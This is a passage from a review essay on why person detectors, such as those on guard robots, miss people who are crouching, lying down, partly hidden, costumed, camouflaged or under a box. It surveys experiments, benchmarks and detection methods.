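They found no real system whose attackers would have to obey these rules. A common motivating example was an altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. Anyone who wants that result can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. The cardboard box is the same kind of solution.

They also ran a small experiment on a model that reads handwritten digits and had withstood many attacks under the usual rules. When they let the attacker change background pixels freely, leaving the digit legible, the model's robustness fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which drew random lines across the image, needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. Reading digits is very different from detecting people in a yard, but the experiment shows that a model that resists tiny changes may still fail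 on large, obvious ones.

Experience with real attackers mostly supports this criticism. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites abundant evidence that attackers use simple tactics. In a 2023 presentation of the work, Apruzzese reported that the team had searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. That search is weak evidence about intruders, because no one can report an intruder who gets past a guard robot unnoticed.

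Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defended research on small changes to a model's input. They conceded that the problem is "highly limited" but argued that its precise rules make progress measurable. They added that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. This is convincing, but the reverse doesn't follow, because a detector that resists every tiny change may still miss a man in a box.

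Their second argument applies to postures as well as pixels. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but someone who searches for it may find it quickly. Testers of guard robots should therefore search for the posture in which the detector is worst at recognizing a person, as well as sampling typical ones.

Gilmer and colleagues also printed a dissent by one of their co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the reply as well. The others had suggested that a model that gets more of the possible inputs wrong should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the number of possible errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find one easily, repeat it and use it against other models. A somersault is easy to think of, and it worked for both men who tried it in the Marines' game. Goodfellow also thought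 it unrealistic to assume either that an attacker is never present or that one always is. For one defence, the trade-off made sense only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

A blog post with the same title as the paper *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research* argues that deciding whether a change preserves an image's content requires a model of what a human would see in it, and that building this model may be as hard as the original recognition task. This objection matters for edited photographs but much less for a guard robot, because whether a man is under the box doesn't depend on how anyone perceives it.

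Later work suggests that the two sides are closer than they appear. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), co-written by Gilmer, presents evidence that errors under tiny computed changes and errors on randomly corrupted images have the same cause, so reducing one should help reduce the other. But the finding concerns image noise, and it gives no reason to expect that a detector made more robust to such noise would recognise a man rolling along the ground.

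### Human guards make mistakes too

Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage, disguises, smoke and odd lighting also deceive human guards, and that even tiny computed changes may mislead people who have only a moment to look. The paper doesn't give a rate at which guards miss intruders, so we can't tell from it whether a guard would have done better than the Marines' robot. An attentive guard would probably have been curious about two giggling men in a moving box. A fair test would show the same approaches to guards who are near the end of a long shift, have the same field of view as the robot, and don't know that a game is under way.

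Robots with the same software and settings have the same blind spots, so a tactic that works on one will probably work on the rest. Human guards, by contrast, differ from one another, and a guard who has been fooled once by someone hiding in a cardboard box is likely to look inside the next one.

Combining guards with detectors helps only if the guards can see what the detectors miss. A guard standing beside the robot can see it, unlike an operator who only receives clips. But the guard's presence also changes what an intruder will try. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a checkpoint with both face recognition and a human guard, and conclude that an attacker would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both, to patterned glasses that fool only the machine.

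## Experiments on unusual posture, movement and body type

In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) tested the effect of posture using computer-generated scenes that showed the same figures in different poses. They work for Gritt Robotics, whose robots move among crews building solar farms. The crews often kneel or bend to work beneath the panels, so a robot that detects only upright people could endanger them.

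### Kneeling and bending workers

Agarwal and colleagues first measured how often kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers, whose postures they call "low poses", appear in the company's data. A person detector marked about 7,000 possible people in 4,300 images, and a second program estimated the positions of each person's joints. The researchers then discarded detections with a confidence below 0.5 or an average joint uncertainty above 150 millimetres. After they removed near-duplicates, 3,762 examples remained, of which 84 (2.2%) were low poses.

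That share was just under 1% in footage from Gritt's own sites but 10.5% in construction images from elsewhere. For comparison, Ono cites an estimate that about 85% of the people in the COCO photographs are upright.

The filter may also have made low poses look rarer than they are. Sorting the rejected people by posture from their estimated joints would not reliably test this, because the filter rejected most of them for having unreliable joint estimates. Adding similar errors to trusted postures produced about as many low-pose labels as the rejected people had. The researchers therefore used four other clues: the shape of the box around the person, the body's vertical span, posture groups corrected for camera tilt, and a classifier based on the image's appearance.

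All four clues suggest that the filter rejected low poses more often than other postures. Depending on the clue, low poses passed at 26% to 66% of the rate for the others. If those ratios are right, and removing duplicates affected all postures equally, low poses made up roughly 3% to 8% of the people before filtering. But nobody has yet checked the rejected examples by hand, and the comparison leaves out everyone the detector missed.

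The researchers then tested detection by rendering 200 construction scenes three times, first with one set of human figures, then with four new figures standing upright, and finally with the new figures in poses taken from the site data. Positions, cameras and lighting stayed the same. The detector was YOLO11s, a small general-purpose model they had fine-tuned on 200 real images of construction workers. It found 54.6% of the 968 people when the new figures stood upright. Changing only their posture reduced that share by about 17 percentage points.

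A crouching person is also shorter in the image than a standing one, and detectors are worse at finding small figures, so size alone could have caused the 17-point loss. To separate the effect of size from that of posture, Agarwal and colleagues rendered the scenes twice more, once with the standing figures shrunk to the height of the posed ones and once with the posed figures enlarged to match the standing ones. They compared these versions on 130 people who were clear of the image edge and did not overlap much with anyone else.

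| Standing compared with posed figures | People | Change in recall (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All figures, original size | 968 | About −17 | −20.3 to −14.4 |
| Restricted group, original size | 130 | −29.2 | −38.1 to −20.8 |
| Restricted group, standing figures shrunk | 130 | −17.7 | −25.6 to −10.2 |
| Restricted group, posed figures enlarged | 130 | −24.6 | −33.3 to −16.4 |

Height therefore explains between 5 and 12 of the 29 points, depending on the direction of the resizing. The researchers resized in both directions because larger figures hide more of each other and smaller ones hide less. Most of the loss remained either way, and that remainder must come from the outline of the body or from how much of it is visible. A shortage of pixels is an unlikely cause, because a kneeling figure is wider than a standing figure of the same height. In the researchers' example,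 the box around a kneeling worker was 0.60 times as wide as it was tall, while the box around a standing worker was 0.37 times as wide.

The result was weaker for OWLv2, a general-purpose detector that searches an image for whatever the user names. Without training on construction images, it lost 14.7 points when the 968 people changed posture and 10.0 points when their heights matched. But on the restricted group, its 95% intervals included zero, so chance could explain the difference.

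The simulation is good evidence that posture matters to this version of YOLO11s, but poor evidence of how many real workers a better detector would miss. Replacing the original standing figures with the new ones raised recall by about 17 points, as large a change as posture caused. The detector had also found 87.5% of the people in a small set of real photographs, so it was already doing worse on computer-generated people before they knelt. The comparison between postures is still fair because it uses the same figures throughout. However, a model trained on far more than 200 construction images might lose much less recall when posture changes.

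Ono's tests with real images suggest that some detectors can reliably detect people in unusual postures. He filmed himself on a swing, where his posture changed constantly, and ran the YOLOv5 family of detectors on 300 of the images. He measured average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector. The largest YOLOv5 model scored 0.978 on ordinary scenes and 0.976 on the swing, while the smallest fell from 0.864 to 0.762. MobileNet-V1, an older lightweight detector, fell from 0.688 to 0.459.

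The test included only one person on the swing, and it was lenient, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by just 20%. It still shows that some detectors can find a person in an unusual posture. However, the large model took 2.7 seconds to process an image on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while the smallest took 0.2 seconds. A robot with little computing power may therefore have to use a smaller model, which is worse at detecting people in unusual postures.

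### People who fall, lie down or ride oddly

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Huang and Ramanan, 2017) had already reported large losses in detection accuracy on photographs of real people. Huang and Ramanan saw a problem with existing pedestrian datasets, which mostly showed people walking along pavements. For their Precarious Pedestrians dataset, they collected 951 images by searching for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider". The images include children running into the road, people tripping, and motorcyclists making dangerous manoeuvres.

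The best existing detector, RPN/BF, missed 54.5% of the people in the test half of these images. Huang and Ramanan had set the threshold to allow 0.1 false alarms per image. That is lenient for a guard robot, which would raise about one false alarm a second if it processed ten images a second. A stricter threshold would miss more people. Huang and Ramanan's own detector, trained on additional real and synthetic images, missed 42.5%. Unusual posture doesn't account for all the misses, because the images also contain more cyclists and more people per image than Caltech, the set of street images used to train the existing detectors.

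For *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues mounted cameras on a tractor and a pickup truck in orchards and labelled people in 76,662 images, separating unusual postures from typical ones. The unusual group consists of people on ladders, and mannequins that fall or lie in the vehicle's path. Crouching people were counted as typical, so the results don't isolate the effect of crouching.

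Each detector's score is its average detection rate, which is the share of people it finds, averaged over settings that range from one false alarm in 1,000 images to one in ten, and from loose to strict requirements for the position of the box. All the detectors in the table had trained on the orchard images, including those of unusual postures.

| Detector | Typical postures | Unusual postures |
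|---|---|---|
| RPN+BF, then the leader on Caltech | 48.8% | 14.0% |
| MS-CNN, another leading street detector | 59.5% | 19.1% |
| MFC, the researchers' own | 62.7% | 41.1% |

RPN+BF, which Huang and Ramanan call RPN/BF, found fewer than a third as many people in unusual postures as in typical ones. The drop was much smaller for MFC, which was trained on the same images. Pezzementi and colleagues attribute this to MFC's separate templates for boxes of different shapes, including the wide boxes around people lying down. They suspect that a detector with one model for all shapes neglects the rare ones. Training examples are therefore not enough if the detector's design makes poor use of them. Grass and weeds also partly hid many of the mannequins, which may explain part of the gap.

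These detectors are now old, and both cameras and models have improved. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk, 2026) tested ten systems for rescue robots on people who walk, stand, sit or lie down, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. The equipment included a 128-layer lidar, an ordinary camera and a thermal camera. Each system had to place a three-dimensional box around the person that overlapped the true box by at least half. The table gives average precision, from 0 to 100, for three of the systems.

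| System | Walking | Sitting | Standing | Lying | Lying, after training without lying people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 62.5 | 33.9 | 21.9 | 23.8 | 0.1 |
| BEVFusion (lidar and camera) | 62.6 | 45.0 | 32.3 | 22.3 | 0.2 |
| PaintFusion (lidar, camera and thermal camera) | 68.0 | 49.7 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 0.2 |

PaintFusion had the best overall score of the ten, 65.4, but it was far worse at finding people lying down than people walking. Extra sensors did not solve this problem, since CenterPoint, using only lidar, did slightly better than PaintFusion on people lying down. These scores can't be compared with the miss rates from 2017, because the images, the task and the measure all differ. But they show that detectors were still poor at finding people on the ground in 2026, even with equipment much better than a single camera.

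Standing is a familiar posture, and the scores for standing people were almost as low, so unfamiliar posture can't be the only explanation. The number of examples of each posture, or the way the scoring assigned false detections to postures, may have lowered some of the scores. The systems may also do worse in a new place. Kramer and colleagues cut each recording into segments of 10 to 50 seconds and divided these between training and testing, so the test used locations that were also in the training data.

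The last column of the table is stronger evidence, because only the training images changed. When Kramer and colleagues removed all the people lying down from those images, all ten systems scored 0.3 or less on people lying down. PaintFusion's overall score fell only from 65.4 to 62.4, so a buyer looking at that score would hardly notice the failure.

The fall to almost zero probably exaggerates how many people lying down would escape notice. A system that was never trained on images of people lying down may still detect something and draw an upright box around it. That box would overlap too little with the true one and count as a miss, but a guard robot could still raise an alarm in response to it.

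### Children and wheelchair users

People can be hard to detect even when they behave normally. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on street images in which they had labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. Even Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight on adults, missed 26.6% of the children and 5.1% of the adults. At night, the average miss rates rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults.

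Similarly, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) found that all 24 of the best-performing methods missed children more often than adults. The paper suggests three possible reasons: children are small, they are scarce in the training images, and they run, play and bend down more than adults.

Detectors may well miss children more often than adults because children are smaller in the image, rather than because of how they look. Li and colleagues found that both children and undetected people tended to have small bounding boxes, and they consider this a likely cause. Agarwal and colleagues controlled for height in the image when they tested kneeling figures, but Li and colleagues did not do so when they compared children with adults. A fair comparison would use a child 1.2 metres tall at 10 metres and an adult 1.8 metres tall at 15 metres, since both appear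 equally tall to the camera. If the detector missed them equally often, size would explain the gap.

The remedy depends on why the detector misses children. A sharper camera should help if the problem is their size, but if the detector has learned the proportions and movements of adults, it needs training on more images of children.

There is much less evidence on wheelchair users. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a traffic light system with separate categories for people with wheelchairs, crutches, rollators and walking sticks. When the system detects one of them on the crossing, it extends the green light by up to six seconds. We can't tell from this design how often an ordinary person detector misses wheelchair users.

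There is reason to expect detectors to miss wheelchair users more often than pedestrians, since wheelchairs are among the rare categories in Embacher and colleagues' driving data, and Kramer and colleagues' systems scored lower on sitting people than on walking ones. But a wheelchair adds large wheels and a frame to the outline, which might make its user harder to recognise or, after suitable training, easier. To find out, testers would have to film wheelchair users and pedestrians at the same distances and report separate miss rates.

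### Posture and movement

A somersault combines an unusual posture with an unusual movement, and the two affect a robot differently. Most of the detectors tested so far process one image at a time, so they receive a man rolling along the ground as a series of still pictures of a curled-up body. They would make the same errors if he held each position still, except for any caused by motion blur.

Some apparent effects of movement are due to shape or visibility. RPN+BF scored 57.9% on moving people in the orchards and 40.5% on stationary ones, and MFC scored 70.4% and 56.4%, but neither detector used motion information. Pezzementi and colleagues point out that vegetation hid the moving people less often and that they spent less time far from the camera.

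Leg position also affects detection in still images. Khoshkdahan and colleagues sorted the pedestrians in their street images by the angles of their legs. At a threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate of their eight detectors was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs straight and together than for people with their legs apart or a knee bent. The difference was almost the same among people taller than 110 pixels, so small size doesn't explain it. Someone standing still may therefore be slightly harder to detect than someone walking, even for a detector that cannot register movement.

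Movement matters more to the tracker, because many trackers link boxes partly by how much they overlap. For example, the box around a somersaulting man might be 0.6 metres wide and 1.2 metres tall as he comes out of one roll, then 1.0 metre wide and 0.6 metres tall midway through the next. If both boxes rest on the same spot, they share 0.36 square metres of a combined 0.96, an overlap of 38%. A tracker that requires 50% would treat them as two objects.

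If a person's body changes too much between detections for the tracker to link them, an alarm rule that needs three linked detections would start counting again. At ten images a second, a body changes less than this from one image to the next, so the problem arises mainly when the detector also misses the person in the images in between. Unusual posture and unusual movement can therefore reinforce each other, because the posture causes gaps between detections and the movement makes it harder for the tracker to bridge them.

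A motion detector should notice a somersaulting man, but the experiments by Pezzementi, Kramer and Agarwal and their colleagues didn't include motion detectors, so they provide no detection rates to support this. A motion detector would miss someone who keeps still, and Pezzementi and colleagues warn that wind in the foliage can cause dramatic changes for any method that relies on motion.

Their orchard videos could be used to test this properly. They left people unlabelled in the first seven images of every video, about one second, to give a motion-based detector time to start up before scoring begins. A tester could run such a detector on the videos of falling mannequins and compare its results with those of a detector that processes single images. To separate the effects of posture and movement, the tester would also need recordings of people holding the same positions without moving.

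### Adding unusual people to the training images

Detectors miss postures that are scarce in their training images, and an obvious remedy is to add more images of them. Huang and Ramanan tested how much this helps. They had only about 475 real training images, so they used a game engine to generate synthetic ones, placing 20 models of people in varied poses in front of photographed backgrounds. They then trained a second network to tell the synthetic images from the real ones, and added the synthetic images it scored as most realistic to the training set.

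| Training images | Miss rate at 0.1 false alarms per image |
|---|---|
| Caltech street images only | 58.8% |
| Synthetic images only | 83.5% |
| Real images of unusual pedestrians only | 72.4% |
| Synthetic images, then real ones | 48.5% |
| Synthetic images, then real and selected synthetic ones, then real ones again | 42.5% |

The detector's design is the same in every row, so the fall from 58.8% to 42.5% measures the effect of the data better than a comparison with RPN/BF does. Synthetic images helped only when combined with real ones. The training seems to have made the detector worse at finding people in ordinary street scenes. Huang and Ramanan report that the final detector did poorly on the Caltech street images, perhaps because the people in their own images had boxes of different sizes and shapes. A guard robot has to find both ordinary and unusual pedestrians, so its developers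 would need to test any retrained detector on both.

More training images improve detection of unusual postures only if they include relevant examples. When Pezzementi and colleagues trained MFC on images from the orange grove alone, it scored 13.0% on unusual postures. Training on the apple orchard alone gave 37.6%, although that set was about a third smaller. Unusual postures made up about a sixth of the apple data and a seventeenth of the orange data. The apple images also included people on ladders, so the number of examples may not be the whole explanation. Training on both orchards raised the score to 41.1%, but adding Caltech's street images lowered it to 38.1%.

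Training on one unusual posture does not necessarily help with another. When Kramer and colleagues trained systems on images that included people sitting but none lying down, the systems scored almost nothing on people lying down. This matters most when the robot faces an adversary, who can switch to a posture that the developers didn't film.

Developers can also use more of the examples they already have. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping a correct box around a kneeling worker for training even when the software can't locate their joints, because a person detector needs only the box. This would cost less than filming more workers, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether it improves detection on a real site.

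## Experiments on people who are covered, costumed or partly hidden

Training a detector on more images of kneeling or rolling people helps only if the camera records enough of their bodies. Parked cars, hedges and other people often hide part of a pedestrian, and an intruder can choose to stay behind them. Detectors miss more people as less of each person shows, and better recognition of bodies can't help when a person is completely hidden.

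### How benchmarks grade hidden people

Researchers compare pedestrian detectors on benchmarks, which are shared collections of labelled street images. Most benchmarks grade people by how much of them is hidden, but Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) found in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* that the grades differ widely between benchmarks. The last column of the table shows how four benchmarks would grade a person who is 38% hidden.

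| Benchmark | Low | Partial | Heavy | Someone 38% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons | Under 40% | 40–80% | Over 80% | Low |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | Under 10% | 10–40% | 41–80% | Partial |
| CityPersons | None | Under 35% | 35–75% | Heavy |
| Caltech | None | 1–35% | 35–80% | Heavy |

A miss rate for "heavily occluded" people therefore means little without the name of the benchmark. In KITTI, a dataset from German roads, annotators choose between labels such as "partially occluded" and "difficult to see" instead of using percentages.

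The percentages also involve guesswork. CityPersons annotators draw a line from the top of the head to a point between the feet, estimating either end if it is out of view. Software then builds a box around the line, 0.41 times as wide as it is tall, and compares it with a box around the visible part of the person. That shape suits an upright person but would be too narrow for the kneeling solar worker described earlier, whose box was 0.60 times as wide as it was tall, so the benchmark's figure for how much of him was hidden would be wrong.

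### How misses increase

The score usually reported on CityPersons leaves out everyone who is more than 35% hidden. Feifel and colleagues object that this can exclude a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. They also collected published results for ten detectors, including the three below. Each figure is a miss rate averaged over nine settings, ranging from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image.

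| Detector | Up to 10% hidden | 10–35% hidden | More than 35% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP (2019) | 7.3% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| BGCNet (2020) | 6.1% | 8.0% | 43.9% |
| APD (2020) | 5.8% | 8.3% | 46.6% |

The miss rate rises only slightly between the first two groups and then about fivefold. F2DNet (2022) did best of the ten on heavily hidden people but still missed 32.6% of them, compared with its headline miss rate of 8.7%.

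A more recent detector shows the same pattern. Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, trained YOLOv8x on KITTI and found that it missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians and 27% of the largely hidden ones. These rates are lower than the older ones, but the studies used different images and grades, so the comparison doesn't show how much detectors have improved.

Broad grades of visibility can't show where detection begins to decline, so Gilroy and colleagues built a test set of 820 people, sorted in steps of ten percentage points from fully visible to 99% hidden. Some of the obstructions were real and others were pasted in. The seven detectors generally began to miss many more people once over half of the body was hidden, though RetinaNet's decline began at 30%. Detection declined in this way whether or not the person's head was visible.

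The miss rate also varies with which part of the body is hidden. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared the miss rates of their eight detectors when each of 17 points on the body was visible and when it was hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden. A typical case is someone standing behind a parked car with only the upper body showing. The average increase was 12.2 points for the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 points for the eyes, ears and nose.

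The comparison probably exaggerates how much more the legs matter than the head. Someone with a hidden ankle usually has a hidden knee too, so the figure for the ankle partly reflects the effect of hiding the knee. A person's eyes count as hidden whenever the person faces away, even if no object blocks the view of the person.

Training a detector specifically on pedestrians narrowed these gaps. For a small version of YOLOv12, training on CityPersons reduced the gap between people with a hidden left ankle and people with a visible one from 32.7 to 20.9 points. But the overall miss rate at this threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%, so the retrained detector must have missed more of the people whose ankles were visible, and the change in the gap alone overstates the improvement.

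### Why partly hidden people disappear from the output

A detector may propose a correct box around a partly hidden person but give it a low score, because few of the features it has learned to associate with people are visible. In one of Gilroy and colleagues' images, a detector called SSD proposed 84 boxes. The only correct one scored 0.22, so a threshold of 0.5 would have removed it. SSD and a lighter version of it found the most people when much of the body was hidden, but they produced roughly 100 times as many false detections as two of the slower, more selective detectors.

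A person standing close to someone else can also be missed when the software discards overlapping boxes as duplicates. Suppose two people have boxes 0.6 metres wide and 1.8 metres tall, and one stands just behind the other, 15 centimetres to the side. Their boxes share 0.45 metres of a combined width of 0.75 metres, an overlap of 60%. If the software's limit is 50%, it keeps only the box with the higher score. Lowering the confidence threshold does not restore the discarded box.

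The detector may have merged the two people at an even earlier stage. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), a paper on detecting people in crowds, includes maps of where a detector's internal activity is strongest. In crowded scenes, the standard detector's activity often blurred neighbouring people into one patch, and it was weak or absent for some people behind obstacles. These maps are selected examples and don't measure how often this happens.

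Merging two people into one detection box is a serious problem for a car that has to track every pedestrian. It matters less for a guard robot in an empty yard, because one box is enough to raise the alarm. It could still matter if one of the two people is allowed to be there and the other is not.

Onyenweaku and colleagues tried to make detectors better at finding partly hidden people, with little success. Covering parts of people in the training images raised average precision on the hard KITTI cases by 0.041 but did not help on CityPersons. Adding estimated distances to the image made one detector worse. Testing in a different city had a much larger effect than either method. A detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 0.88 on KITTI but only 0.45 on 350 street images from Lagos.

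They then used the distance estimates for something else, which was to tell whether a detected person is partly hidden. A person's height in the image gives one estimate of how far away they are. Software that estimates depth gives another, based on the nearest surface inside the box. In one image, a pedestrian's height implied a distance of 20.8 metres, but the nearest surface in the box was only 13.6 metres away, because it belonged to whatever stood in front of the pedestrian. The researchers multiply the depth, d, by the height of the box in pixels, h:

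score = d × h

A low score suggests occlusion. When one pedestrian was heavily hidden and another was fully visible, the hidden one received the lower score about 91% of the time. A robot could respond to a low score by moving to get a clearer view. However, the method only scores people who have already been detected, so it gives no warning about the 27% whom the detector misses.

### Costumes and bulky clothing

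A person in a dinosaur suit is in full view but has the outline and surface of a dinosaur. Self-driving car companies have treated this as a practical problem for over a decade, mostly because of Halloween. *Google’s Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015) reported that Google was using children to teach its prototype cars to recognise children even in unfamiliar costumes. The company had invited employees to bring their costumed children to a party at its headquarters, according to IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015). One child came as a papier-mâché planet with legs, and another wore painted cardboard boxes to look like a character from the video game Minecraft.

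Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, later described in a blog post how its cars would respond to a group of people dressed as dinosaurs and dancing on a street corner (Waymo, 2019). The company wrote that its system "recognizes there is something strange going on" and drives more cautiously. This is a sensible response for a car, which can slow down without deciding whether the dinosaurs are people. But a company's description of its own product is weak evidence, and the post contains no detection rates. It also doesn't show how a guard robot would perform if it raised an alarm only for objects labelled "person".

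The company now also simulates such encounters. Waymo (2026) presented a model that generates artificial camera and lidar recordings of rare events, including one of a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Engineers can change a scene by describing the change in words, so they could test how well a car detects the same pedestrian crossing the same street in ordinary clothes, a heavy winter coat and a costume. Waymo did not report how well its cars detected the pedestrian in the T-rex scene. Engineers would also need to check simulated results against real recordings, because replacing one set of computer-generated figures with another changed recall by about 17 points in the solar-farm experiment.

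No controlled test of person detectors on costumed people appears to have been published, and the nearest evidence is indirect and mixed. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results suggest that a costume that conceals the legs might cause more misses than a mask, but the hidden legs in their study were usually behind something, whereas a costumed leg still moves and takes up space in the image. The largest YOLOv5 model detected Ono well as his outline changed on the swing, but he was wearing ordinary clothes. Neither finding is enough to estimate how often detectors miss people in costume.

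### Camouflage

Camouflage makes a person blend into the surroundings, unlike a dinosaur suit, which stands out. A camouflaged soldier may have an ordinary human shape and posture, but the detector has trouble separating the soldier from the bushes. The Marine's fir branches both broke up his outline and made him look like vegetation.

Most images in datasets of camouflaged things show animals. *Camouflaged Instance Segmentation In-The-Wild* (2021) introduced 5,500 images of people and more than 90 animal species, with camouflaged subjects in about half of the images. *Camouflaged Object Detection with Feature Grafting and Distractor Aware* (2023) criticised two of the most widely used training sets for containing too little camouflage made by humans. Such camouflage accounts for under 10% of the 2,500 images in CAMO and is lacking in the 10,000 images of COD10K. Methods trained on these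 sets have therefore learned mainly from animals whose colours match their habitat. To address this, the paper introduced ACOD2K, a dataset collected largely by searching the internet for terms such as "military camouflage", "body painting" and "Ghillie suit", a garment covered in strips of material that resemble foliage.

These datasets are useful for training but poorly suited to estimating how often a guard robot would miss a camouflaged intruder. Most are used to measure how accurately software traces the outline of a concealed object in a still image. A test of a guard robot would need to measure whether it detects that someone is there, and how many false alarms it raises in an empty wood. Photographs from the internet also leave out the most effective camouflage, because an annotator can only outline a person whom someone has spotted.

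Video would be closer than still images to what a robot records, and camouflage that works in a still image may fail when its wearer moves. *MM-CamObj* (2024) mentions a 2018 dataset made for detecting camouflaged personnel. The dataset's images come from video clips of different natural scenes, with varied camouflage patterns and lighting. A tester could compare detection on single images with detection on the clips to measure how much movement helps the detector.

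### Detecting clothes instead of bodies

Ono's HitoMi-Cam deals with unfamiliar outlines by ignoring body shape and detecting the material of a person's clothes. Cotton, polyester and wool reflect light in characteristic ways, especially in the near-infrared, just beyond the red light that people can see. These fibres account for about 80% of the world's textile market, according to a Textile Exchange market report that Ono cites.

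The camera has four lenses, each with a filter that admits a narrow band of wavelengths, centred on 457, 565, 645 or 735 nanometres. Each pixel has four brightness values, and a very small neural network uses only these values to classify it as clothing or something else. Ono trained the network on measurements of 84 kinds of clothing and 35 background materials. The software then groups neighbouring clothing pixels and draws a box around each group. Because the network classifies each pixel separately, the wearer can be standing or curled up without affecting the result.

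The prototype was also fast, processing 23.2 images a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, although the images measured only 253 by 190 pixels. In a first check under clear skies, it detected 71 of the 84 kinds of clothing Ono had trained it on.

Ono then compared it with ordinary detectors in three kinds of scene. The table gives average precision, calculated with the lenient 20% overlap rule described earlier.

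| Detector | Ordinary scenes | Clothes laid on the ground | Person on a swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HitoMi-Cam | 0.340 | 0.935 | 0.957 |
| YOLOv5l, a large general-purpose model | 0.968 | 0.538 | 0.970 |
| EfficientDet-L0, a lightweight model | 0.780 | 0.370 | 0.733 |

HitoMi-Cam's clear lead in the middle column comes from the test on the empty clothes described earlier. The true boxes surrounded only the clothes, which are what HitoMi-Cam is designed to detect. Ono intended the scene to represent a search for disaster victims and made it difficult in relevant ways, with wet clothes, shade, vegetation and blue tarpaulins. But a real victim would also have a head, hands and perhaps a recognisable outline, which would help the ordinary detectors.

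The swing scene is better evidence because it shows a real person wearing clothes that were not in the training data. HitoMi-Cam did much better there than the lightweight model and slightly worse than the large one. The large model needed 1.7 seconds per image on the same computer, so HitoMi-Cam's advantage here is similar accuracy with far less computing.

HitoMi-Cam's score in ordinary scenes, 0.340, is partly a result of the scoring method. The system often marked only a person's shirt or only their trousers, and it merged people standing close together, in one case drawing one box around five people. A guard robot would still have raised an alarm in those cases. Other errors were real misses, which occurred when clothes reflected light much as the background did.

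Ono reports fewer false alarms for HitoMi-Cam than for the other detectors in every scene. But he set the other detectors' confidence threshold to 0.01, which keeps nearly all of their candidate detections, so this comparison favours HitoMi-Cam. He also chose the reported model from 42 training runs and does not say how much the results varied between them.

The method depends on daylight and on knowing its colour. Before filming each scene, Ono photographed a white plate to correct for the lighting. A patrol robot would have to make this correction automatically as conditions changed. Ono has not shown that the camera works at night. Mud, water and dust alter how fabric reflects light, and someone wearing very little has little fabric for the camera to detect. Clothes on a washing line should cause false detections.

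In principle, HitoMi-Cam could detect someone in a fabric costume, whatever the costume represents, though Ono didn't test any. It can't detect clothing that is out of view, such as the parts covered by branches or everything worn by someone inside a cardboard box. If the camera mistook cardboard for fabric, it would also react to empty boxes.

### A person under a box

When a box covers someone completely, as one seems to have covered two of the Marines, an ordinary camera records only cardboard. Gilroy and colleagues' occlusion scale stops at 99%, so it doesn't include this case. Lowering the confidence threshold can't help unless the detector starts to label boxes as people.

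The system would have to infer that someone is there from what the box does. Boxes don't normally cross a yard unaided, stop, and then continue in the same direction. How strongly this points to a person depends on how often boxes move for other reasons, and Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds after the observation = odds before × (chance of the observation with a person inside / chance without one)

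Suppose, for illustration, that one box in 10,000 on a site conceals a person. A box moves five metres. The chance of this is 90% if someone is inside and 0.1% if not, since wind or a rope might move it. The probability that the box conceals someone rises from 0.01% to about 8%. The box then stops and sets off again, towards the robot. The chance of this is 50% if someone is inside and 1% if not. If the two observations are independent, the probability rises to about 82%. On a windy site with many empty boxes, both movements would raise the probability much less.

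This inference requires the robot to track the box. A detector with a fixed list of categories may not detect cardboard boxes, which would leave the tracker with nothing to follow. OWLv2, which searches for whatever the user names, could in principle search for boxes, and other software could then compare their positions over time. A robot that stores each box's position could detect that one had come closer even if it never recorded the box moving.

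Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, might make the inference more directly. They can describe an unusual scene without a fixed list of categories, and their training text may include stories of people hiding in boxes. *MM-CamObj* addresses a related weakness by providing images and instructions for training such models on camouflaged scenes, along with a benchmark for testing them. But a camouflaged animal is still visible to the camera, so a good score on that benchmark would not show that a model can infer the presence of someone it cannot see.

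A test of whether a model can tell that someone is hiding under a box would have to use video or a series of images, because a single photograph of a box looks the same whether the box is occupied or empty. It would also need empty boxes that move, pulled by a cord or pushed by the wind. The tester should ask the model to describe anything unusual, since asking whether someone is under the box suggests the answer. If the model reports a person under every moving box, it has only learned to flag moving boxes. That might be enough for a guard robot if few boxes on the site move for other reasons.

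## Experiments with clothing designed by computer to defeat a detector

Adversarial clothing works only on software, unlike a costume or a cardboard box, which can also conceal the wearer from people. The wearer can stand upright in full view, and a human guard would simply see a person in a garish print. If a detector misses someone standing this way, the cause can't be posture or occlusion.

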